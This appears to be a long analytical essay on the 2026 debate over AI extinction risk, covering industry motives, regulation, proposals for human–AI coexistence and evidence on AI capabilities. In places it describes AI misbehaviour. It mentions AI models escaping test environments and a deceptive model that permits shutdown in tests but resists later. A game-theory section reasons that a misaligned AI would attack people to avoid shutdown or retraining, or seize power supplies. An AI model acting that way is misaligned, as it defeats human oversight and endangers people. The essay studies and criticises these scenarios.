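Philip Ball argues in Prospect, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that talk of doom gives the industry authority as well as money. He says technology companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, so the danger is taken as proof of their genius. When Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer "Wow". Ball wants journalists to ask why building AI makes someone an authority on human extinction. The question is fair because people who train models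 know a lot about how models behave and much less about how armies, markets and governments would respond to them.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all these stories "clearly false". His first reason is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or something similarly permanent. He also cites Hinton and Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun. Of the three, only LeCun runs an AI company, worth $3 billion, and only he says he isn't worried. Others gave up money to speak. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a promise not to criticize OpenAI.

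"Just as worried" may go too far. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, and it was not among the top ten concerns. Both results can be true, since one survey measured the odds respondents gave and the other measured what worried them. Alexander has still shown that many people with nothing to sell take the danger seriously.

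He also points out that company leaders had this fear before they ran companies. A 62-page record from October 2013 shows Amodei debating superintelligence risk with Yudkowsky, at a time when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei did not work in technology. By 2017 Amodei was an ordinary employee at OpenAI and worried about an arms race between developers. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

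This record makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented the fear to sell shares, but the fear may still have been commercially useful. Seymour notes that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015, so investors may have rewarded people who sincerely believed a story that was also good for fundraising.

Alexander's last argument, that a plot like this would be "incredibly dumb", has good support. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Frightening the public is also a good way to attract regulators, and AI shares fell in the days after the September warnings. If danger sold software, advertisers would presumably use it, but Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency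 and entrepreneurial empowerment. The examples he gives offer help with book clubs, fan letters and eulogies.

That leaves investors and recruits as the most likely audience. Swoboda and colleagues report that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction does. So the case for a deliberate sales campaign is weak. Serazio makes the more modest claim that sincere warnings can make AI look valuable as a side effect. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how large the effect is.

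### Distraction from present harm

In the Intercept article *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Natasha Lennard (2026) argues that talk of extinction is convenient for executives whether or not they believe it, because it lets them avoid discussing harm that has already happened. She finds the timing suspicious because Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for a slowdown within about a week, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was uniting left and right.

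The timing is weak evidence because the calls also came days after Coxon's post and weeks after AI models escaped from test environments. Lennard herself notes that AI executives signed a similar warning in 2023, and a warning that people repeat for years will eventually coincide with something awkward for the industry.

Branko Marcetic makes a better argument in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He accepts that superintelligence is worth worrying about, but he thinks AI is dangerous now because it makes mistakes and people trust it anyway. According to CNN, an American special operations analyst used a chatbot in the spring of 2026 to report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot made up a cargo of parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and military planes had already taken off to help intercept the ship when officials realized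 the report was nonsense.

He and the other critics want governments to deal with a long list of existing problems:

| Area | Harm | Raised by |
|---|---|---|
| War | False intelligence reports; AI targeting in Gaza; reliance on Palantir's Maven software before a strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls | Marcetic |
| Education | Students who leave assignments to AI and come out with weaker memory and critical thinking | Marcetic |
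| Work | Software that directs Amazon warehouse staff and fires slow ones; trauma among low-paid content moderators | O’Sullivan |
| Policing and borders | Facial recognition of protesters; biased predictive policing; voice analysis of asylum seekers | O’Sullivan |
| Environment | Energy use; pollution from Musk's AI company in a largely Black part of Memphis | O’Sullivan |
| Public life | Synthetic content that hides the truth; AI-made nude images | O’Sullivan, Tenbarge |
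| Mental health | Social media feeds that promote anxiety, depression and eating disorders | O’Sullivan |

The example of the Chinese ship makes it hard to separate present dangers from catastrophic ones because, as Marcetic himself points out, a war between the United States and China could go nuclear. Better checks on military AI would help with both kinds of danger.

O'Sullivan argues that the distraction happens mainly in institutions. Money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful calculation, pays for research on superintelligence and draws young researchers into it. He says that laws follow the same priorities. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned labour and discrimination, but it put its strongest obligations on developers of very large models.

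Critics say that talk of extinction increases investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for technology that does not exist yet. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harm. They find the argument "largely unsupported". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed the one about catastrophic risk. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the verdict is not neutral, but readers can check the reasoning.

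The paper also cites Biden's executive order as proof that politicians had not forgotten bias, fraud and lost jobs. Both descriptions of the order are accurate, because it covered many present harms but was strictest about future ones. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so it is weak evidence of American policy since then.

The best direct test of whether talk of doom distracts people from AI's immediate harms is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a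 control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the items from real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harm did not fall correspondingly, and in the first experiment it rose by 0.18 points. One result did suggest that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, those who had read about extinction rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment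 did not reproduce it. People in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not stop people caring about deepfakes or lost jobs, at least for a few minutes. They did not measure what newspapers print, what foundations fund or what legislators have time for. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, likewise concludes that the experiments weigh against distraction of individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

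Other recent work shows little sign that fear of extinction crowds out other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings about extinction have not mobilized the public for long, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, talk of extinction is a poor way to distract the public from other harms. Specialists also worry about other risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for the period up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by the centralization of power with 24% and disinformation with 22%.

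O'Sullivan could still be right about institutions. Readers can worry about two things at once, but a legislature has limited time for hearings. To settle the matter, someone would have to show that work on present harm lost money or time because of extinction talk, and Newsom's record suggests that it didn't.

### Rules that shut out competitors

Regulatory capture happens when companies turn the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. Alexander considers this the most popular version of the corporate plot. If AI could kill everyone, governments might trust only a few well-connected companies to build it. O'Sullivan says that warnings let executives pose as "humanity's reluctant guardians". Libertarians also make this complaint. In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI more consolidated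 and less transparent.

Regulation can favour big companies, because many of its costs are the same whatever a company's size. A $5 million safety audit would cost 0.05% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion annually, and half of it for a start-up that takes in $10 million.

But OpenAI has mostly fought the rules that its warnings seem to call for. Altman has written that AI companies must "work within the democratic process". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* points out that OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed, and sent a sheriff to the home of an advocate for a later transparency bill. According to a personal essay by jeanne-s, the company also lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act and argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk.

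Brockman's political spending follows the same pattern. In August 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that he and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were backing Leading the Future, a $100 million network of political committees meant to support AI-friendly candidates and oppose those it sees as holding the industry back. Quartz has since quoted Brockman as saying that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". By then, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million trying to defeat Alex Bores, a congressional candidate and the chief architect of a set of state AI laws.

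Anthropic's lobbying is closer to what it says in public. It gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that the company also raised more ordinary interests with lawmakers, including export controls, energy infrastructure and Defense Department purchasing.

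OpenAI's record is hard to reconcile with regulatory capture and is better described as hypocrisy, since a company that wanted safety laws to keep out competitors would not spend money blocking them. Anthropic is more open to the charge of regulatory capture, because the rules it supports could burden smaller rivals. But Anthropic would have to obey them too, and bills such as SB 1047 focus on the largest models, which start-ups rarely train. Such a law would be more of an obstacle to a start-up about to become a serious rival.

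AI could also become concentrated in a few companies without any new law. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, defends a fallback plan in case governments cannot agree on a global pause. Companies that take alignment seriously would try to stay ahead, then pause together to do safety research, and release superintelligence just before less careful rivals caught up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that this is equivalent to an openly domineering plan for American supremacy, because in both, people convinced that they are the good guys race ahead to be in control.

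Buterin's comparison is a little unfair, since Alexander would prefer a global pause that applied to everyone. But proof of good faith would not remove the danger Buterin identifies, because people who sincerely believe that only they can be trusted with a technology may concentrate power more determinedly than people who only want to make money.

### What a speaker's motive can show

Even if all three claims were true, AI might still be about to kill everyone, because a company can profit from an accurate warning, as makers of smoke alarms do. Leigh Phillips made this point to fellow socialists in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), which Jacobin published the day after Seymour's article. Some of the industry's harshest critics agree that exposing hype is not enough. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, say it "falls woefully short" as a way of understanding what is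 going on.

Showing that the warning is false requires an argument about AI itself, and Seymour offers one. He says that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that pessimists mistake a description of its regular outputs for a cause of its behaviour. But a goal in MIRI's sense doesn't require an inner life, as its Stockfish example showed.

Motive matters when people have to take a speaker's word. The strength of a warning as evidence depends on how much likelier the speaker would be to give it if it were true than if it were false. If an insider would warn the public 80% of the time when the danger was real and 20% of the time when it was not, the warning should multiply a listener's estimate of the odds of danger by four. If the insider would profit from the warning and would give it 80% of the time either way, it should leave that estimate unchanged. A motive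 to exaggerate can therefore cancel a warning's value as evidence, but it can't turn the warning into evidence of safety.

By this test, Coxon and Kokotajlo deserve more weight than a chief executive who is about to sell shares, because speaking out cost them money or risked it. LeCun's reassurance should be discounted as much as Amodei's alarm, since both men run AI companies. This discount applies to what insiders say they have seen or privately fear, but not to a published argument such as MIRI's, because anyone can examine its steps without trusting MIRI.

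## The case for coexistence between people and AI

Almost everyone in the argument over AI wants people and AI to coexist, but they mean at least four different things by it. Some want AI to stay a tool under human command, while others want citizens to build it into democratic life so that democracy works better. A third group wants people to bargain with AI systems as agents with their own interests. A fourth wants an international slowdown to give everyone time to prepare for a future with superintelligence.

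The proposals rest on different assumptions about alignment. A superintelligent tool is safe only if it reliably obeys, so keeping one under human command means solving alignment first. The democratic uses mostly involve AI that already exists and need only ordinary reliability. Bargaining suits a world in which AI has goals that people dislike and don't know how to change. A slowdown can begin before alignment is solved but has to last until then.

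### A tool under human command

Microsoft AI published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in mid-September 2026, within a week of Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page code will guide the company's models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for those models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

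Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, 2026). It requires a model to let people shut it down, and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. The second requirement is a sensible response to instrumental convergence, the concern that AIs with very different goals would all resist shutdown and gather power because doing so helps them achieve those goals. An AI that would truly rather fail than break a rule has little reason to do either.

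Suleyman wants the same for superintelligence. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* describes his plan for subordinate, controllable systems that keep people "at the top of the food chain". The plan assumes that an AI can be far more capable than its owners and still have no aims apart from theirs.

Pope Leo XIV, too, wants the law to treat AI as a tool. InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that on 30 October he told a meeting of AI researchers at the Vatican that machines are instruments, not persons, and warned against giving them rights or legal personality. He also wants people to keep oversight of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. According to the news agency AFP (2026), he argued that developers of AI agents should clearly bear responsibility for what the agents do. This concern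 is practical as well as religious, because if a court could hold an AI liable as a person, its developer might blame the AI for any harm and leave the victims to sue a defendant with no money.

Neither the code nor the Pope's principle makes an AI obedient. A code of conduct can state a safe goal, but it does not ensure that a model adopts that goal, which is the problem MIRI calls inner alignment. A deceptive model could allow itself to be shut down in every test and still resist when it mattered. Microsoft can add controls outside the model for weaker systems, as the normal-technology view recommends, but the rules matter most for systems strong enough to ignore them. The rules may also cost Microsoft business, since customers could switch to a rival whose models finish tasks that Microsoft's models abandon.

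Even if Microsoft succeeded, the political problem would remain, because a perfectly obedient AI would obey a president who was planning a coup. The Pope seems more alert to this than Microsoft. The Associated Press reported in *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) that he considers it most urgent to identify international institutions that can put ethical principles for AI into practice. A company's rules for its own products can't replace such institutions.

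### AI in democratic life

Most citizens have neither the time nor the expertise to monitor their government. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) describes a good scenario in which citizens' AI agents partly make up for this by comparing what politicians say with the evidence and with what they said before. Politicians who expect their claims to be checked immediately have less reason to make dubious ones.

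Part of this already exists. In 2016 Brazilian activists launched Operação Serenata de Amor, whose software, Rosie, identifies suspicious expense claims by parliamentarians and makes them public. Page also cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants, in which people who used AI to look into political questions became better at telling true information from false. They improved about as much as people who used an ordinary search engine. This is reassuring about AI's accuracy, but it suggests that its main benefit so far is convenience. People who have never bothered to check what a politician says may not ask an AI about it either.

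AI can also help citizens speak to officials. *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) points out that government agencies can easily dismiss general comments on a proposed rule but take specific ones more seriously. Most people don't have time to learn the details, and AI can help them write something specific. By one 2025 estimate, people were using AI for a fifth of public submissions to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

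If people use AI to send agencies more comments, the agencies need AI to read them. Schneier and Sanders call this an arms race and expect any advantage in it to be temporary. Fake comments can also flood the process. In 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on internet regulation, broadband companies orchestrated millions of fraudulent ones against it, and a 19-year-old student submitted millions in favour. Officials could use AI to find the best arguments among the comments, or to send polite replies while ignoring what people wrote. AI companies profit either way, so Schneier and Sanders want stronger antitrust rules and public alternatives to corporate AI.

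Some experiments use AI to help people agree. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the "Habermas Machine", named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that fair and open discussion makes political decisions legitimate. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the winning statement. Members then criticize the statement in writing, and the system revises it.

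The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Members' opinions also tended to move closer together. The revisions gave weight to dissenting members' criticism, so the successful statements did not simply repeat the majority view. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues got similar results in an online citizens' assembly whose members were demographically representative of the United Kingdom.

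A 56% preference for the AI is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The experiments are good evidence that AI can summarize a disagreement fairly and cheaply, which matters because a city could not afford a skilled mediator for every five residents. They are weaker evidence that AI can improve politics, because participants never argued with each other directly, nobody had to live with the result, and the AI did not check whether participants' opinions were based on facts.

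A larger trial in 2025 tested the idea in a real community. Officials around Bowling Green, Kentucky, worked with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to ask residents what their area should be like in 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people proposed almost 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes on them, and AI helped sort and summarize the results. More than 2,300 ideas won support from at least 80% of those who voted on them. But the participants had chosen to take part, and people can easily agree that a town needs more doctors without agreeing to pay for them. Residents could also only advise officials. Farrell sees democracy as a peaceful struggle over power, and on that view, agreement among residents matters only if somebody has to act on it.

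Page accepts that the same technology could produce a much worse result. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants to watch about 16 million people, or roughly one for every 60. AI could give a dictatorship one agent per citizen at a fraction of the cost. His good scenario therefore requires that AI agents serve the individuals who use them, and that AI companies have little central influence over what the agents tell people. This is the weakest point in the case for democratic AI, because a few companies make the most capable models and could give every citizen's personal fact-checker the same slant.

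Like the Microsoft code, this proposal would fail if a superintelligence wanted to deceive people, because it would mediate well only until it had a reason to stop.

### Making peace pay

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argue that people would be safer if certain AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They consider systems of roughly human ability that can make long-term plans and whose goals differ somewhat from ours because alignment has partly failed. Their argument does not depend on whether AI is conscious or deserves rights.

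Today an AI system is its owner's property. A company whose AI shares only 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI can foresee this, and since shutdown or retraining would stop it from pursuing its own goals, it has a reason to attack first. People can foresee that too. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the result with a table of payoffs. "Attack" means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for people includes shutting the AI down. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

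| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0; people 5,000 | AI 3,000; people 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI's payoff is 1,000 if it fights back and nothing if it stays peaceful. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. The AI therefore does better by attacking whatever people do, and people face the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, each side ends up with 1,000, although both could have had 3,000 by staying peaceful.

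A promise not to attack would not help, because no court would be left to punish whoever broke it. Giving AI only a right not to be deleted would not help much either. Suppose that owners could still make an AI work for them but had to treat it better. The AI would obey only if that gave it more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. People would honour the arrangement only if it left them more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone. With 5,000 to share, both conditions can be met, for instance if the AI gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. If a successful attack were worth only 3,999, no division would satisfy both sides. The AI would also know that people could cancel the protection as soon as it became burdensome.

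Trade works differently because it makes both sides richer. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time it could use as it liked. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and the AI would need property rights to keep what it earned. Salib and Goldstein suppose each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than either could get from a successful attack.

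That result depends on how much the AI gains from each trade:

| Situation | AI's payoff from attacking peaceful people | AI's payoff from staying peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| No rights and no trade | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,667 trades worth 3 each to the AI | 5,000 | 5,001 |
| 1,667 trades worth 1 each to the AI | 5,000 | 1,667 |
| Trades worth nothing to the AI | 5,000 | 0 |

When each trade is worth 1, peace can still be the better choice, but only after 5,001 trades. When trade is worth nothing to the AI, attacking is again its best choice whatever people do, no matter how many trades are possible. People's own gains from trade then don't protect them. If they expect an attack, they do better by attacking too, and both sides are back to 1,000.

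Peace could also collapse while trade still has value. An AI that keeps its past earnings will compare the value of an attack with that of the remaining trades. If it expects only 1,000 more trades, worth 3,000 in total, it will do better by attacking now. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation depends on neither side knowing when the game will end. They are less convincing about impatience, which they say would generally just mean that more trades were needed. If each trade were worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, which is not enough to deter an attack. In practice, there might be billions of trades with very little waiting between them, so a moderately patient AI could still prefer peace.

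Even when trade is valuable, conflict remains a second stable outcome in the payoff table, because an AI that expects people to attack will attack, however rich it could have become. Salib and Goldstein think that giving AI legal rights would help here too, by showing it that people intend to cooperate. They cite evidence from human conflicts. For example, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. This is encouraging evidence about people, but it may not apply to AI, because human traders could not copy themselves or replace everyone they traded with.

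### How long people would have something to sell

People might still have something to offer even if AI surpassed them at everything. Salib and Goldstein use the example of a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 of legal work, so she pays an accountant $300 to do them more slowly. Economists call this comparative advantage. A superhuman AI whose goal was to find prime numbers might likewise hire people to maintain its servers, so that it could use its own computing power to find primes.

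Coexistence through trade works only if people do not use up whatever the AI is short of. Nobody needs advanced computer chips to stay alive, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring people. An AI short of energy would be more dangerous, because people need energy for food and heat. Salib and Goldstein say it would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Humanity's fate would then depend on which resource ran short first.

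Rights would also make no difference if the first such AI were strong enough to destroy humanity without losing anything by it. MIRI describes an AI of this kind, so the proposal offers no protection in the scenario that the strongest pessimists fear. It could help with weaker systems, but it could also make them stronger, because an AI that can own property can buy more computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI to improve itself without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence. They argue that the rights make these prohibitions enforceable, because an AI that has money can be deterred by the threat of losing it.

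They conclude that rights, where they matter at all, are more likely to reduce danger than to increase it. This relies heavily on their model, in which an AI of this kind almost certainly attacks if it has no rights. If ordinary controls would have contained it anyway, the rights would mainly help it get rich. The rights might also speed up gradual disempowerment, since AI systems that own property could peacefully outbid people for land and energy.

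The Pope's objection also applies here. Salib and Goldstein point out that companies already have these rights without being human. But a court can send a company's directors to prison, while an AI might have no human in charge of it. The law could make developers liable alongside their AI, which would address the Pope's worry about responsibility but not his view that machines should have no rights.

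In *Against Desperation*, a LessWrong post from November, Nissa Seru (2026) makes a moral case for treating AI as more than a tool. Seru writes that humanity "declared war on these minds before they were born" by relying on making them obey. Seru expects AI to surpass top human experts within three years, probably without the alignment researchers are seeking, but does not think this would mean people had lost. People might still flourish alongside AI that is alien in many ways yet often wants good outcomes for them. Seru's first piece of advice is to keep promises made to models, since nobody will believe a promise from someone who has broken earlier ones. The second is to avoid treating AI in ways that would cause people agony in its position.

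Keeping promises requires little sacrifice and could also help under Salib and Goldstein's theory, because trade needs trust. The advice about mistreatment is harder to follow. A commenter asked at which stage of training the mistreatment begins, since a language model produces nonsense at first and takes on a stable character only later. The greater weakness is that Seru gives no reason why an AI with bad goals would return the kindness. Salib and Goldstein at least explain what a selfish AI would gain from peace. Seru's argument depends on AI already caring about people to some degree, which Seru attributes to "some stroke of grace".

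### A slowdown that other countries can check

Seru doubts that anyone will meaningfully slow AI down. The main proposal for doing so is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* is a story about what the group thinks should happen. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, by ten years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wants a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries develop AI gradually.

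Daniel Kokotajlo explained the plan on the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). It starts by forbidding the rapid loop in which AI improves AI. Under the plan, companies also publish how they train their models and what values they give them, though customers' conversations stay private. Slower progress and less secrecy let other companies and countries catch up, so nobody has sole control of the best AI. The agreement also has to be reversible. If it breaks down, the parties destroy the data centres they have built since it began, because otherwise the race would restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power.

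Each government would regulate its own companies and could check on the others. According to the plan, this is feasible because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. It puts the initial cost of checking equipment at under $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. Someone could still run a secret project on smuggled chips, but the plan argues that it would be too small to keep up.

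*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) proposes a stricter version, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop dangerous advances while leaving current AI applications available. The coalition would limit the number of calculations anyone could use to train a model, and track AI chips to check compliance. This limit would weaken as researchers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power, so the proposal would also restrict dangerous research. Compliance with that restriction would be harder to check because ideas can spread without a data centre.

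*AI 2040* makes a less obvious argument to accelerationists, that even its slowdown would bring faster economic growth than any period in history. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers". In the scenario, the world pauses AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI is better, faster and cheaper than top human experts. Countries limit their economies to doubling once a year, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and a "citizens' dividend" supports everyone else. If nobody has solved alignment by then, the pause can continue indefinitely.

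The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at only 5 to 20%. Even if they did, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these figures imply a chance of about 4 to 17% that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo still considers every alternative worse, because he thinks that under current conditions AI is more likely than not to turn on people. A low chance of adoption is a good reason to prepare other plans as well, but a poor reason to reject this one, since opponents could then defeat any plan by predicting that it would fail.

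Timing is one difficulty. In the interview, the American president decides whether to seek the deal in 2028 or 2029, but Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He now suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first, without waiting for a treaty, and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers largely build on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

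Kokotajlo compares the agreement to the way the United States and the Soviet Union constantly coordinated during the Second World War while spying on each other. He also thinks governments have a selfish reason to sign that they lacked with nuclear weapons. An arsenal is unlikely to turn on its owner or make a president a dictator, but superintelligence could do both. This is a fair point if leaders believe it, but a leader who expects to control superintelligence might see the prospect of unlimited power as a reason to keep racing.

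The promise to destroy new data centres is the least believable part of the plan. Governments would have to keep it just after the agreement had collapsed, when each most feared that the other was cheating. A country that destroyed its machines first could lose the race that followed. The promise would be more credible if inspectors from both sides could disable the machines remotely, but then each government would have to let a rival switch off much of its economy.

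If the plan succeeded, it would also leave people in the position that Kulveit and colleagues fear, because by 2037 most Americans in the scenario depend on a state that no longer needs their work. The plan's transparency rules and competition between AI companies would give citizens some protection, and a functioning democracy might provide the rest. But even before anyone built a superintelligence, a long pause at expert-level AI would test whether people can keep power after losing their economic value.

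## Evidence on whether AI is taking power from people

People who say that AI has already won can mean that it outperforms people, that people hand it their decisions, or that people can no longer take control back. Each claim can be true without the others. Chess programs have been unbeatable for about two decades, but people don't use them to make decisions outside the game. The Dutch welfare software led to thousands of families being falsely accused of fraud, and it didn't have to be smarter than a competent official to do so. Only the third claim would mean that people had lost power for good, and it has the least evidence.

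### What AI does better than people

Mathematics gives the clearest results, because other mathematicians or a checking program can establish whether a proof is valid. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* describes results that OpenAI published in August 2026. An internal version of its Astra model found new results on ten open problems, and people then wrote up the arguments with the model's help. The computing used to find the results would have cost a customer of OpenAI's Sol model about $2,000. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which Alexander cited against Pinker.

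A count of solved problems can be misleading, though. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the hundreds of problems Paul Erdős posed. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier without anyone noticing. Erdős also worded some problems ambiguously, so Bloom had to work out the sensible version. The research group Epoch AI tries to account for differences in importance by asking mathematicians to help grade the unsolved problems in its collection. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that by July AI had made "significant autonomous contributions" to research mathematics, and gives as an example the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

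The best-known measure of AI capability in software comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems. METR rates a task by how long a human expert would need for it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the leading model in January 2026 was Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about twelve, but METR had so few tasks of that length that the true figure could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours.

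The tests have become less informative as models have improved. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried before had failed. METR could not find the upper limit of the model's ability with these tasks alone. The weaknesses METR found were mostly in judgement. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and concentrated on the wrong information. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This matches what Kapoor and colleagues found when expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents.

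Those findings are half a year old. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. AI clearly outperforms people at a widening range of tasks, particularly those whose results a computer can check. It is harder to say how far AI lags behind people at choosing what to work on, and older tests will tend to exaggerate the gap. None of this settles how much power AI has, because Narayanan and Kapoor are right that ability and power are different.

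### What people hand over

People at AI companies have handed a great deal of work to AI. Claude now writes most of the code at Anthropic. The company estimated that Claude, supervised by people, led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. In a summary of that work, METR (2026) said that AI agents were already doing significant engineering at these companies.

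METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal figures for training and computing power and on interviews with staff. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the speedup.

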